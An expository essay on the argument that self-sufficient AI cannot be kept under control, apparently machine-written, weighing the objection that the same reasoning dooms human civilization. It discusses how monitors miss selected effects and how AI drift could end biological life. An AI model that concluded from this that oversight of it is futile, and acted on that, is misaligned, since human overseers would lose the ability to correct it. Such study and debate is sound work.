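# Accepting that human civilization is also uncontrollable and headed for self-caused catastrophe

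## The argument that advanced AI cannot be contained, and the objection from civilization

The uncontainability argument is a position in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Its defenders hold that no method of control can keep a self-sufficient AI system from eventually making Earth lethal to humans. A self-sufficient system is machinery that keeps itself going without people. It learns, replaces its own worn-out parts, and runs the mines and factories those parts come from. No such system exists today.

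The main version of the argument is called substrate-needs convergence (SNC). A substrate is the physical material a system is made of and must maintain, such as silicon hardware or living tissue. According to SNC, natural selection works on machine parts much as it works on organisms, so parts whose effects on the world happen to serve the needs of their own hardware will last longer and multiply. Because hardware and human bodies need very different surroundings, the planet would gradually come to suit the machines. Much AI safety research aims at "alignment", meaning AI whose goals match what humans want, but defenders of SNC claim that even a system that starts out aligned would drift away from those goals.

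Critics have noticed that little in this reasoning seems specific to AI. Human civilization also has a vast number of parts that nobody fully controls, and it too faces pressure to grow. If the argument is right, then civilization must destroy itself as well. The critics conclude that something in the argument is wrong, but some defenders accept that civilization is headed for a self-caused catastrophe. Whether this answers the objection depends on the details of the argument, especially one of its steps.

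### Where the argument came from

SNC began with Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist from outside the AI safety field. Introducing him in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Jim Rutt called Landry's writing on AI risk "fairly voluminous." Much of it is in Landry's own analytical notation, and few AI safety researchers had read it.

Remmelt Ellen brought Landry's argument to LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place, and to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which shares many of its readers. Ellen coordinates research on stopping or pausing AI at AI Safety Camp, a program that organizes research projects, and he calls Landry his mentor. He says the first draft he read put him off, and that he questioned Landry at length before he was persuaded. He then wrote several summaries for the two forums. The comment threads were long and often bad-tempered.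 Readers complained that they could not find the proof, and Ellen objected that they dismissed the argument before they understood it.

The clearest statement came from a third person, Will Petillo. He mentions in his LessWrong comments (*All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*) that he hosts welcome meetings for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* he condensed SNC into nine steps, and Ellen helped edit the text for accuracy. Petillo wrote that he was not taking a position on whether the argument is true. He aimed only to show that it is plausible, which takes much less than showing that it is likely or proven, and he noted that some SNC researchers do claim a proof.

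### The nine steps

Petillo defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI that can maintain itself and is powerful enough to shape world events. He pictures it as a population of components rather than one mind. The argument depends on this picture because selection works on populations.

1. No system can completely sense, model or act on the wider world. Sensors take in limited and noisy input, and every model leaves something out. Petillo puts full prediction of an action's consequences in the same class as a perpetual motion machine: extra intelligence doesn't make it possible. (The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses the same comparison for permanent AI safety as a whole, according to the reconstruction of his views in *Why They Disagree* (2025).)
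2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Because of such effects, some newly learned or newly built parts will push toward growth more than the system intended. Cancer is the model here. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but some resist and kill the body. In an AI the variation could come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit, from code learned out of new data, or from old parts connected in a new way.
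4. Selection favors the growth-oriented parts over the parts that stick to the original goals. This is a matter of degree. A part that leans a little toward growth has an edge over one that doesn't lean at all, and loses to one that does nothing else.
5. Preserving the goal-directed parts against this pressure would take more control than "any system of any type" can have.
6. Over time the parts that serve their own needs most efficiently replace the rest. Petillo's example is toxoplasma, a parasite that changes its host's behavior in a way that helps the parasite spread. An AI might even benefit from the equivalent infection, as a body benefits from healthy gut microbes, and then the change would spread faster still.
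7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs. Factories make silicon wafers at temperatures, and with chemicals, that would kill a person.
8. Self-sustaining artificial systems will have a competitive advantage over living ones. Petillo says very little about this step and leaves its likelihood to other writers.
9. So the AI gives way to the pressure to expand and, over the long term, destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

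Some of these steps are weaker than their summaries suggest. The wafer example in step 7 shows that the inside of a furnace is deadly, but people work safely a few rooms away. The machinery would kill everything on the planet only if it kept expanding until no room was left for anything else, so step 7 depends heavily on step 6. Petillo anticipates this objection and argues that selection acts on every part of the system all the time, so the skeptic must explain why some patch of the biosphere would stay off limits forever. That is a reasonable defense of a plausible scenario, but it is not enough for a proof, because the burden is on the person claiming that the outcome is certain.

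In the comments, Petillo asked whether anything like SNC would apply if laboratories bred bioengineered creatures to do the work of advanced AI. A defender of the argument replied that it would not, or only to a limited extent. The exchange helps to distinguish step 5, which is meant to show that the drift cannot be stopped, from step 7, which is meant to show that it would be fatal to humans.

### Control, selection and step 5

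Nearly everyone in the discussion agrees that step 5 is the crux, and Petillo conceded to a critic that the conclusion fails if it is false. Step 5 claims that the amount of control needed exceeds the amount available, so the meaning of "control" matters a good deal.

*Limits to Control*, a forum page of definitions for research in this area, defines system A as controlling system B if A can influence B to bring about the states that A wants. Controlling a fully autonomous AI requires a loop in which the controller detects an effect, models it, simulates where it leads, compares the result with the target, and corrects the effect in the outside world. The target is very low, since "safety" requires only that the conditions an AI creates stay within the range humans need to survive. "Long term" means forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice.

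"Control" has that sense from here on. An uncontrollable system can still respond to a lot of influence, but it has no detect-and-correct loop good enough to keep its effects survivable for as long as it exists. Even a country with a competent government and a fire brigade might be uncontrollable in this sense.

Landry and Ellen contrast the control loop with natural selection, which is also a kind of feedback. The loop can act only on effects that the controller detects, models and corrects in time, and it misses some at each stage. Selection doesn't depend on these stages. Any effect that helps a part of the system persist or multiply will make that part more common, whether or not anyone notices why. Suppose an unplanned quirk makes a maintenance program order slightly more spare parts than it needs. Sites that run it break down less often, so the system copies the program to more sites.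 A monitor that tracks only output and breakdowns registers an improvement and misses the system's growing use of material.

Ellen, commenting under Petillo's post, describes this as a contrast between the effects that a controller can detect, model, simulate, evaluate and correct, and the effects that feed back into the survival or spread of the parts that caused them. He holds that the second set is much larger and that intelligence can't close the gap, because more intelligence takes more components, and adding components greatly increases the number of ways they can interact.

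A commenter objected to Petillo that engineers already run very complicated systems with tiny failure rates, and that a superintelligence would presumably do better. A careful operator, the commenter added, can spend extra resources on backups so that small errors cancel out instead of compounding. Petillo's follow-up, *Lenses of Control*, largely responds to this objection. He grants that engineers are good at making things do what they were designed to do, and that jet planes seldom crash. But engineers have put far less effort into controlling how jets affect society and the atmosphere, or how military uses steer the next generation of designs. His other example is the plough, which raised food production but was also an important factor in dense populations, wealthy elites, social ranks and large-scale war, all of which created new demands for technology. No inventor of the plough could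 have managed those effects. On this view, SNC concerns errors of this kind, where a technology's effects extend far beyond the narrow part of the world its designer worked on.

How bad such errors get depends on whether they cancel or grow. In a box of gas, the motions of the atoms average out, and a simple law predicts the pressure. When three bodies orbit one another, even a tiny error in the starting measurements grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. Petillo thinks a self-sufficient AI's interactions with the world would resemble the three-body case. In *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, he compares the AI's control system to Hari Seldon, the character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who steers history with small, well-placed nudges. Chaos averages out at large scale in Asimov's universe, but Petillo argues that in the real one the forecasts would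 keep failing, and stronger interventions would only have larger side effects.

He has also tried to put the dilemma into a formula, in one of his LessWrong comments:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here y is AI's impact on the world (positive is good), x is the AI's capability, a is the rate at which the power of the control system scales, and b is the rate at which the surface to be controlled scales. If a = 2 and b = 3, the impact is +0.125 at a capability of 0.5, zero at 1, and −900 at 10, so the system goes from slightly useful to disastrous as it becomes more capable. Swapping the two exponents changes the result at 10 to +900. The formula captures the disagreement well, but the result depends on the exponents, and the formula provides no way to determine them. Step 5 amounts to the claim that b is always larger than a.

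Controllers often succeed against processes whose details they can't follow, so the contrast between the two spans, though real, doesn't show that control must fail. A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and almost nothing else about the air. If safety only means survivable conditions, an AI trying to protect humans would not have to catch every selected effect. It would have to catch those that add up to dangerous changes in things like temperature, air or toxins, early enough to reverse them. Ellen replies that temperature and pressure are the easy cases, and that countless subtler conditions would shift as well. He also points out that backups work in aircraft partly because the software isn't constantly rewriting itself. Both points have some force, but neither rules out control for every possible system, however well it is built.

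A proof would settle this, but so far there doesn't seem to be one that outsiders can check. When a reader under Petillo's post asked for a link to the proof of step 5, Ellen replied that unfamiliar reasoning takes a long time to convey, and cited Gödel's incompleteness theorems as a precedent. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, an AI Safety Camp project that Ellen led, described the gap more openly. Landry had formalized his reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and analytical language that other researchers could not readily use, and nobody had yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation. The plan was to build one on a toy model. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had spent many hours on the argument with Landry, proposed to let simple binary functions stand in for the AI, vary their complexity and how thoroughly they scramble information (their "hashiness"),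 and ask when a second function can still keep the output within a desired set.

In June 2025 several of these people were due to meet in Kentucky for a workshop. The organizers' announcement, HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop*, treats whether enough control over AI can be kept as an open question. It lists a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?", and its reading list gives his own paper on the subject as forthcoming. Petillo's introduction to his series, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, nonetheless describes the theory as one on which a safe self-sufficient machine ecosystem is impossible in principle. Step 5 is better read as a conjecture with some good intuitions behind it.

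### The objection that the argument proves too much

Step 5 applies to "any system of any type", which includes an ant colony, a corporation and a civilization as well as an AI. Petillo's account of selection is just as broad, since he says selection operates on every aspect of every system, all the time. His most vivid examples of failed control, the plough and the jet plane, come from human history, so a reader who has accepted step 5 because of them has already accepted a claim about humanity.

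This leaves the argument open to the familiar criticism that it "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would also prove something false. In the eleventh century, for example, Anselm of Canterbury argued that the greatest conceivable being must exist, since a being that existed only in the mind would not be the greatest. The monk Gaunilo replied that one could prove the existence of a perfect island the same way. He didn't need to identify the faulty step in Anselm's argument to show that there was one.

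Petillo himself raises the equivalent problem for SNC in *Lenses of Control*. Premises 1 to 5 below paraphrase his argument. Premise 6 is step 5 of SNC, unchanged, and the last two lines show how a critic uses the result.

1. People cannot foresee the full consequences of what they do.
2. Some of those consequences change people's surroundings in ways that change what people want.
3. Adaptive pressure favors actions and motives that lead to growth.
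4. The fastest local growth often comes from pushing damage onto others or drawing down what everyone shares.
5. The planet is finite.
6. No system of any type can have enough control to hold such pressures back.
7. Therefore humanity will necessarily destroy itself, even without advanced AI.
8. But humanity's self-destruction is not a necessity.
9. Therefore one of the first six premises is false, or 7 doesn't follow from them.

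This is a reductio, in which the premises lead to a conclusion nobody should accept, so at least one step must be rejected. Premises 1 to 5 are hard to dispute, at least as claims about what often happens. Premise 6 is the contentious one, so it is the natural one to reject, and step 5 of SNC depends on it.

For line 8, the critic needs only the claim that civilization could survive, not that it will or probably will. But the historical record supports this claim less than one might think. Although humans have lived in cities for thousands of years, they have had industry on a scale that could damage the whole planet for only the last two or three centuries, and SNC is a claim about what happens over hundreds of years.

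The objection applies only to the universal form of the argument, which is how Petillo wrote it. It doesn't show that advanced AI would be safe, or that anyone knows how to control it. It also doesn't rule out a narrower step 5 that applied only to self-sufficient artificial systems and gave a reason specific to them.

A critic of Ellen's on LessWrong made the same point differently. If eight billion uncoordinated human minds, running on messy brains inside an industrial civilization, have some way to survive, the critic asked, why couldn't an aligned superintelligence at least copy it? The critic expected the superintelligence to find something much better, but copying would be enough for the argument. This version is more constructive than the reductio. The critic uses civilization as a working example of a large, loosely controlled system that doesn't wipe out humanity, and suggests that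 the AI imitate it, rather than asking which premise is wrong.

The word "uncoordinated" also matters here. Civilization has no central controller with good sensors and a consistent aim, while an aligned superintelligence might have both. If civilization can manage without them, the superintelligence ought to manage too. Ellen would resist that inference because, on his account, the surface to be controlled grows faster than the ability to control it, so the AI could be worse off despite its advantages. But that again sets b against a, and it needs its own argument.

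Both versions assume that civilization can survive. The acceptance reply is to deny this. Petillo's own reply, the disanalogy reply, is to grant it and look for a restraint on humans that AI would lack.

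## What it means to accept that civilization is also uncontrollable

The two replies disagree about line 8 of the reductio, which claims that humanity's self-destruction is not a necessity. Petillo accepts the line. In *Lenses of Control* he concedes that "we are starting to run into planetary boundaries", including climate change, and that the effect on the Earth's long-term habitability remains to be seen. But he calls these problems "solvable" because people can still steer policy and technology in a better direction. In his view, humans' dependence on the living world keeps pulling them back from endless growth, while an AI would have no similar restraint.

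Someone who gives the acceptance reply rejects line 8 instead. On this view, the critics correctly extended SNC to civilization, and their only mistake was to find the result absurd.

The wording of Petillo's step 5 helps to separate the two replies. It sets a limit on how much control any system can have, but compares that limit only with the needs of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A defender of the disanalogy reply can therefore say that civilization needs less control than an AGI would, and that this amount is within the limit. Accepting the parallel in full means saying that civilization also needs more control than any system can have.

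That is a very strong claim, and people who call civilization self-destructive often mean something weaker.

### Three strengths of acceptance

The acceptance reply can take a tendency form, a forecast form or a necessity form. A person holding each might put it like this:

- Tendency: "Our economy rewards growth that wears away the things we live on, and it will end badly unless we change it."
- Forecast: "Civilization will probably destroy itself within the next few hundred years."
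- Necessity: "No institution, technology or change of heart could keep civilization from destroying itself."

The tendency form is compatible with the disanalogy reply. Petillo himself describes forces that pull people toward growth on narrow measures, to the detriment of everything those measures leave out, but he thinks other forces balance them.

A forecast goes further because it includes a guess about how people will respond. Someone might think the danger is obvious and the remedy affordable, and still predict that governments will delay until it is too late. But even a forecast of 99.9 percent is weaker than the necessity form, which has to hold whatever people choose to do. Almost certainly nobody will walk backwards across Antarctica next year, but somebody could.

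According to the first two forms, the control that civilization has now, or will probably have, falls short of what it needs. According to the necessity form, even the most control it could ever have would fall short. A civilization might be managing itself very badly today and still have plenty of room to improve.

SNC's defenders make the strong kind of claim about AI. *Lenses of Control* defines SNC as the theory that AGI "will necessarily destroy all biological life." A critic commenting on Ellen's post *The Control Problem* wrote that the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with, and asked "where's the logical necessity" of ruin on Earth. Ellen replied with the point about untracked side effects, which explains why good intentions might not be enough but not why ruin would be logically necessary.

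So civilization has the same status as AI only under the necessity form, and only if the predicted outcome is as severe. SNC ends in the extinction of humans and other life, while many predictions for civilization are of collapse, in which a society permanently loses much of its organization and population but some people survive. A person could believe that every industrial society must collapse without accepting about civilization what SNC's defenders claim about AI.

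### What Landry and Ellen say about civilization

Landry comes closest to the acceptance reply. He gave Jim Rutt three long interviews on AI and civilization in 2023. The transcripts are rough, so their exact wording isn't fully reliable, but his position is fairly consistent across them.

In the first, on The Jim Rutt Show, Landry claimed that technology is toxic under any coherent definition of the two words. By toxicity he means too little or too much of something, as when a body is short of a mineral or full of lead. Living systems move materials in cycles, while technology takes them from one place and leaves them in another, often a landfill, creating a shortage at one end and an excess at the other. Landry also said that technology is displacing humans much as humans displaced animals, and he agreed when Rutt remarked that this continues "irrespective of AI or not".

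Landry doesn't build the necessity form out of these claims, though one could. He recommends using technology "neither too much, nor too little", and says that humans, as conscious beings, can slow its advance and compensate for its harm, at least for a while. He says only that civilization will "maybe" collapse over the next 50 to 150 years. He was almost casual about the chance that narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, might end civilization. "Civilizations come and go", he said, and people might do better next time. He said that with AGI there would be no next time for humans or any other creature.

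In the second interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry argued that if energy use kept growing as it has for a thousand years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's well within 400 years. That date looks much too early, since reaching such temperatures by then would take growth of about 5 percent a year, roughly double the pace of the industrial era. His conclusion that growth can't continue as it has still holds with a later date. Rutt replied that growth could simply stop, for instance if people capped energy use at around 4,000 watts per person, which he said was about Portugal's level. Landry agreed that people's capacity to make such choices together offers the most leverage. Later he said he thinks humans can make wise choices at scale, though he admitted nobody has done it before. He also wants to use technology to repair the damage from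 earlier technology, and imagines building mountains in North Africa to bring rain to the desert.

The third interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 189*, is about how to design a civilization that could last a thousand years. Landry called this "not guaranteed" and warned that people might go extinct through a single bad mistake or by running out of resources. But he said people could make choices good enough to last for centuries, because even though they couldn't predict the long-term outcome, they could work out what conditions a sustainable society needs.

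That answer is hard to reconcile with his view of AI, where he treats the inability to predict as fatal. In the second interview he said that failing at any stage of the control loop, from knowing an AI's inputs to blocking its unsafe outputs, is enough to rule out safety. But if a civilization can last a thousand years without long-range prediction, at least one large system can do without it. Landry would probably answer that human choice is fundamentally different from mechanism. He told Rutt that machinery can't replace choice, and that nothing within engineering could counteract the drift toward what machines need, which leaves only people's collective decision not to start. He seems to exempt human communities from the limits he places on engineered systems. This is another version of the disanalogy reply, based on choice instead of the biology that Petillo relies on. It needs a good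 deal of defending, because communities are also physical systems and also work with poor information.

Ellen has said less about civilization and tends to resist the comparison. In one LessWrong exchange, a critic suggested that a machine civilization might develop a taboo against exploiting the living world, much as most Hindus in India choose not to eat cows. Ellen replied that examples from human society don't help, since SNC is about self-sufficient machinery, and that cows need almost the same surroundings as people. He added in parentheses that evolution had not selected human tribes to deal with problems on the scale of climate change.

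The parenthesis is the closest Ellen comes in that exchange to judging civilization, and it supports only the tendency form. Evolution didn't select people for heart surgery either. Lacking an instinct makes a task harder, but people often make up for it with science, training and institutions. Landry makes the same observation about evolution and concludes that people will have to learn the skill deliberately.

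### Petillo on technology that becomes obligatory

In a comment, WillPetillo describes how civilization's bad course might come about. A technology that gives its users an advantage "becomes obligate" because everyone else must adopt it or fall behind. Using it then changes people's surroundings and habits, which shape what they value. This feedback can lead to outcomes that nobody likes, not even the technology's creators.

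Cars are a familiar example. They began as a convenience for the first drivers. Once most people in a region drove, shops and employers moved to places that were hard to reach on foot, so the remaining pedestrians had to buy cars too. By then a voter might sincerely want wider roads, even though nobody had set out to build a town where walking was useless.

In really bad cases, Petillo writes, such loops lead to "self-terminating catastrophes", which in the past were local and could now be global. This is the most pessimistic thing he says about civilization in the comment, and he hedges it, since the loops only "sometimes" go wrong. He also thinks that people who notice the pattern push back against it, through planning or through customs whose original purpose they have forgotten. (He warns that these intuitions may stray from what SNC actually asserts.)

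In another comment he lists scientific warnings of doom that he thinks were sound. He says global cooperation averted the loss of the ozone layer and has so far averted nuclear war, though with terrifying near-misses and no guarantee for the future. He made the list from memory and it isn't a careful survey, but it shows his view. Someone who held the necessity form could count these successes only as delays.

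The ozone case also shows that a technology is obligatory only while competitors are free to use it. A company that gave up ozone-destroying chemicals alone would have lost business to its rivals, but an agreement that bound the rivals too removed most of that disadvantage. Such agreements are hard to reach and enforce, so Petillo's mechanism is a real reason for worry, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

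### Stronger claims from outside the debate

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes and speaks about threats to civilization, moves in circles close to Landry's. He helped found The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and society. One of its essays, on the idea of progress, argues that "on our current trajectory" the effects of ever more powerful technology "will end civilization's story". This is a forecast of what will happen if people don't change course, not a claim that the outcome is inevitable. Schmachtenberger's interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast is titled *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*, which also implies that people can change course. In it, he proposes rapid progress in "social technologies", which would guide the physical ones and make people able to hold their growing power safely.

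*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post, argues that extinction is the default outcome for any civilization because competition punishes whoever spends resources on survival. According to the post, this would be true even if nobody had ever thought of AI. In its example, a monster will wake in 200 years and kill everyone unless humanity makes a large but affordable effort to stop it. Leaders who pay for the effort lose ground to leaders who spend the money on growth or weapons, so the post predicts that the monster will almost certainly win.

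This is close to SNC with people in place of machine parts. Like Petillo's account of obligatory technology, it leaves out the fact that competitors can sometimes bind one another. The post also makes a probability argument that seems at first to turn a modest risk into a certainty. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent per century, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, 37 percent of lasting 10,000, and 0.004 percent of lasting 100,000.

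The arithmetic is right, but these numbers assume that the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in each period given that none has happened yet, never falls. If it started at 1 percent per century and halved every century after that, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98 percent. To show that catastrophe is inevitable, one would have to show that nobody could keep pushing the rate down. The writer believes that the rate will probably rise, but doesn't claim that it can't fall. The post compares survival to sailing against the wind, which is slow and tiring but physically possible. It opens with a warning that the whole model could easily be wrong.

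None of these people states the necessity form, and it would be unfair to attribute it to any of them. Landry and Petillo say things that contradict it, Ellen's remark is far too weak to amount to it, and the two boldest claims are forecasts. Someone could still hold the necessity form, and the full parallel with AI requires it.

### Two societies that overuse their soil

A simple example helps show how the three forms differ. Suppose two farming societies live in similar valleys. Both clear their hillsides to feed growing populations, and rain begins to wash the soil away. Any family that leaves land fallow goes hungry sooner than its neighbors, so few families do. In the first valley, the villages eventually agree to terrace the slopes and limit grazing, and the soil recovers. In the second, the villages argue about who should go first until the harvests fail and most of the people die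 or leave.

Before the agreement, the tendency form of the claim is true of both valleys. The first valley's later recovery doesn't make it false of that earlier period, because a valley can be "on a bad course" and still change course.

Forecasting failure could also have been reasonable for both valleys. If eight of ten earlier valleys in this condition had failed, an observer would have been right to give each of these two an 80 percent chance of failure. It would take a long run of recoveries, not just one, to refute that estimate.

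The necessity form fails in the first valley. The villagers there had too little control at first but later gained enough, so enough control must have been possible. The second valley's ruin doesn't establish necessity there either, because the villagers may have been able to gain enough control even though they didn't. Their neighbors' success with the same rain and slopes suggests that they could have.

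The necessity form needs a time limit, or no recovery could ever count against it. A defender might say that the first valley has only postponed its ruin, and that could be true, but the same could be said of any recovery. SNC's own scale of hundreds of years would work as the limit. If the terraces hold for 500 years, the valley has kept its effects on the soil survivable over the kind of period SNC is about.

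The defender does better to argue from scale. Villagers can trade with their neighbors or move away when a harvest fails, but humanity as a whole can't. Rutt mentioned the Fertile Crescent, the ancient farming region of the Middle East, as land so degraded that it can't recover on its own, yet humanity survived the damage because people could live elsewhere. A recovered valley therefore shows that a society can correct its own destructive growth, but leaves open whether a civilization that fills the planet could.

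## Whether accepting the parallel saves the argument about AI

A defender of SNC who adopts the necessity form for a civilization that fills the planet can answer the critics' reductio. A reductio works only if its conclusion is false. If humanity really must destroy itself, the critics have derived a truth from SNC's premises, which doesn't show that any of them is false.

Both sides accept that if no system of any type can have enough control, then humanity must destroy itself. The critic argues that humanity doesn't have to destroy itself, so some system could have enough control. This is modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P). The defender argues that no system can have enough control, so humanity must destroy itself. This is modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). Both inferences are valid, so choosing between them depends on whether a person is more confident in step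 5 or in humanity's ability to survive.

Philosophers call the defender's move "biting the bullet", which means keeping a theory by accepting a consequence that most people find unacceptable. For example, some strict utilitarians, who judge acts only by the total well-being they produce, accept that a surgeon may kill one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. Most people think a theory that permits this must be wrong.

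No experiment could settle what the surgeon should do, but the claim about civilization is factual, and physics has a well-known case of a factual implication that was hard to accept. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition held by the French Academy of Sciences. One judge, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed light consisted of particles. He worked out that if Fresnel were right, a bright spot would appear in the middle of a small round disc's shadow, which he considered absurd. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and saw the spot.

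Poisson's reductio failed and Fresnel won the prize, but people had a reason to believe that light is a wave because Arago observed the spot. If Fresnel's supporters had merely said they accepted the spot, they would have been consistent, but nobody else would have learned anything.

### What acceptance adds to step 5

Read universally, step 5 implies that civilization will ruin itself, so nobody can consistently think step 5 is more likely than ruin. Someone who gives ruin a 5 percent chance can give step 5 at most 5 percent. Accepting the parallel removes this limit, but that alone doesn't make step 5 more likely.

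Independent evidence that civilization will ruin itself would make step 5 somewhat more likely to be true. Suppose a reader gives step 5 a 10 percent chance of being true, thinks ruin is certain if it is, and thinks civilization still has a 50 percent chance of ruining itself through war or bad luck if it isn't. The total chance of ruin is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the reader learns that civilization will ruin itself, the chance that step 5 is true rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.55, or about 18 percent.

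That is a modest gain from a dramatic discovery. Many people who have never heard of SNC already expect ruin, so if ruin came, it would be only weak evidence that step 5 is the explanation. Poisson's spot was much stronger evidence for the wave theory because hardly anyone who believed in particles expected it. If the chance of the spot under the particle theory had been 1 percent, the same calculation would have raised the probability of the wave theory from 10 percent to about 92 percent.

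If the reader instead comes to expect ruin *because of* step 5, the probability of step 5 stays at 10 percent, because the reasoning is circular. When a critic offers civilization as an example of a large system that can survive, the defender answers that civilization is doomed. The defender can't use step 5 to support that answer, since the example was supposed to test step 5. The two beliefs are consistent, but together they give an outsider no reason to adopt either.

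In the comments under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a reader argued that an aligned AI that understood SNC would shut itself down, like a villager who is bitten by a werewolf and kills himself before the full moon to protect his neighbors. A defender of SNC objected that the story's premises already contained its conclusion, and that such reasoning "tells us nothing new". Whether or not this was fair to the reader, the same objection applies to anyone who infers civilization's doom from step 5 and then uses that doom to defend step 5.

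A critic who rejects step 5 because civilization could survive also needs a reason to think so, other than the assumption that step 5 is false. If neither side has independent evidence, neither can show that the other is wrong. That is acceptable for Petillo, who claims only that SNC is plausible, but not for anyone who claims to have proved it.

### Which of the nine steps apply to civilization

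The defender also needs the parallel to be close. In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo lists the features of an AGI that give selection so much scope. The system learns, what it will learn is uncertain, and it learns in an open-ended range of new environments. Its many components each learn different things, and they affect one another and their surroundings in feedback loops. All of this describes eight billion people about as well as it describes an AGI, so the early steps of SNC transfer easily, but the later ones don't.

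| Step of SNC | Does it carry over to civilization? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits on sensing, modeling and acting | Yes | Governments and markets also work with partial, noisy information |
| 2. Unforeseeable effects | Yes | People constantly rebuild their own tools and institutions |
| 3. Some parts push toward growth more than intended | Yes | Companies and armies can outgrow the purposes people had for them |
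| 4. Selection favors those parts | Mostly | Competition often rewards growth, though customs and institutions copy less exactly than software |
| 5. The control needed exceeds the control possible | As a limit, yes; as a shortfall, only with a further argument | The limit covers "any system of any type", but Petillo compares it only with what an AI needs |
| 6. Self-serving parts replace the rest | Partly | Aggressive firms can displace cautious ones, but all of them still need living people |
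| 7. Machines and living things have incompatible needs | Only in part | Factories need deadly conditions inside them, but people are living things |
| 8. Artificial systems outcompete life | Only in part | Industry displaces wildlife but can't run without people |
| 9. All biological life dies | Not as it stands | The conclusion depends on steps 7 and 8 |

SNC's explanation of how control is lost therefore mostly applies to civilization too, but its explanation of why the result would kill everyone applies much less.

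Landry would dispute the entry for step 7. In his second interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he argued that institutions and AI systems aren't very different, since both are abstract patterns that depend on physical things such as buildings and machines. Making those things takes temperatures far above what living cells can survive, often around 1,500 degrees Celsius. He concluded that the choices institutions make in their own favor are hostile to life, just as a machine's would be.

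Rutt was not convinced. He guessed that all the world's chip factories would fit in less than a hundred square miles, and its data centers in perhaps a thousand. He said the worst environmental damage comes from farming, which has left people and their livestock outweighing all other mammals by about 20 to 1. Landry replied that the toxic effects of industry spread far beyond the factory, and that demand from cities drives the expansion of farmland.

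Landry is right about both, but Rutt's example creates a bigger problem for step 7 than either of them mentioned. Cattle and wheat need roughly the same temperatures, air and water as people. If farming has done the most damage, then civilization has harmed the living world mainly by multiplying organisms made of the same materials as the ones it harmed. This is good evidence that growth can be destructive, as steps 3 and 4 suggest, but little evidence that incompatible materials explain the destruction.

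### A dilemma for the defender

The argument needs a reason why uncontrolled growth would lead to extinction. In SNC, the reasons are that machines have an incompatible substrate and a competitive advantage. Civilization has only a little of either, so a defender has to decide whether steps 7 and 8 are essential.

If they are, the critics' parallel fails and there is no need to accept anything about civilization. Some of Ellen's answers point this way. A critic of his post *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that an AI could foresee the danger and move itself onto biological hardware. Ellen replied that a system built like living tissue at every level would no longer be artificial, and that if it were still made of standardized parts, the argument would apply as before. On this account, the danger comes from what a system is made of, and a civilization of living people is already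 made of safe material.

A defender who takes this route might still keep step 5 universal and say that civilization's drift isn't fatal to people, but that is the disanalogy reply, which also makes it unnecessary to accept the parallel.

If steps 7 and 8 are not essential, then limits on control and selection for growth are enough to ruin any complex system on a finite planet. Accepting the parallel with human civilization is then unavoidable, but the argument is no longer about AI in particular, because it doesn't depend on silicon or superintelligence. Anyone can test the theory on other systems with many varied parts. This makes it much broader than the theory Petillo introduces in *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which is about fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems.

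A defender could accept the parallel and try to save the argument about AI by saying that all complex systems head for ruin and AI would simply get there sooner. Ellen says something similar. He reports Landry's estimate that self-sufficient learning machinery would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the whole ecosystem, and compares this with the 3.7 billion years between the origin of carbon-based life and the mass extinction that humans are now starting to cause. This comparison makes humanity look like a much slower version of the same problem, produced by organic life. That is closer to the acceptance reply than his remark about tribes and climate change is.

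But the four reasons he thinks machines would be so much faster are all specific to machines. They could repurpose functions that already exist in AI software, while early life had to start from nothing. Code copies easily between standardized parts. Factories can reproduce hardware in days to months, whereas people take decades to grow up. And the conditions that machines need differ more from the present state of the Earth, so they would have more to change. Landry's figure is a rough estimate that the post doesn't derive, but if it is right, machines would be more than seven million times faster. A limit on control that applies equally to every system can't explain any of that difference.

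This compromise also gives up part of Petillo's position. He writes that the gap between the control an AI needs and the control it can have is "a difference in kind, not a difference in degree". If AI is just a faster case of what happens to everything, the difference is one of degree, and the debate becomes about how fast it happens.

### How the body keeps cancer in check

A defender who insists on the universal version must also apply it to the human body, since "any system of any type" covers bodies as well as civilizations. The body is an awkward test case because Petillo uses it as a model of how control fails.

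Athena Aktipis, who studies cancer from an evolutionary perspective, describes cancer cells as "cheaters" in a system of cooperating cells. Harvard Gazette's *Harvard talk envisions path to containing cancer* (2018) reports on a lecture in which she showed a crested cactus with tumor-like clusters of abnormal growth. She called the lecture "Why Cancer Is Everywhere" because the problem affects plants as well as animals. This fits steps 3 and 4 of SNC very well, because wherever many cells cooperate, some will mutate in ways that make them multiply at the expense of the rest.

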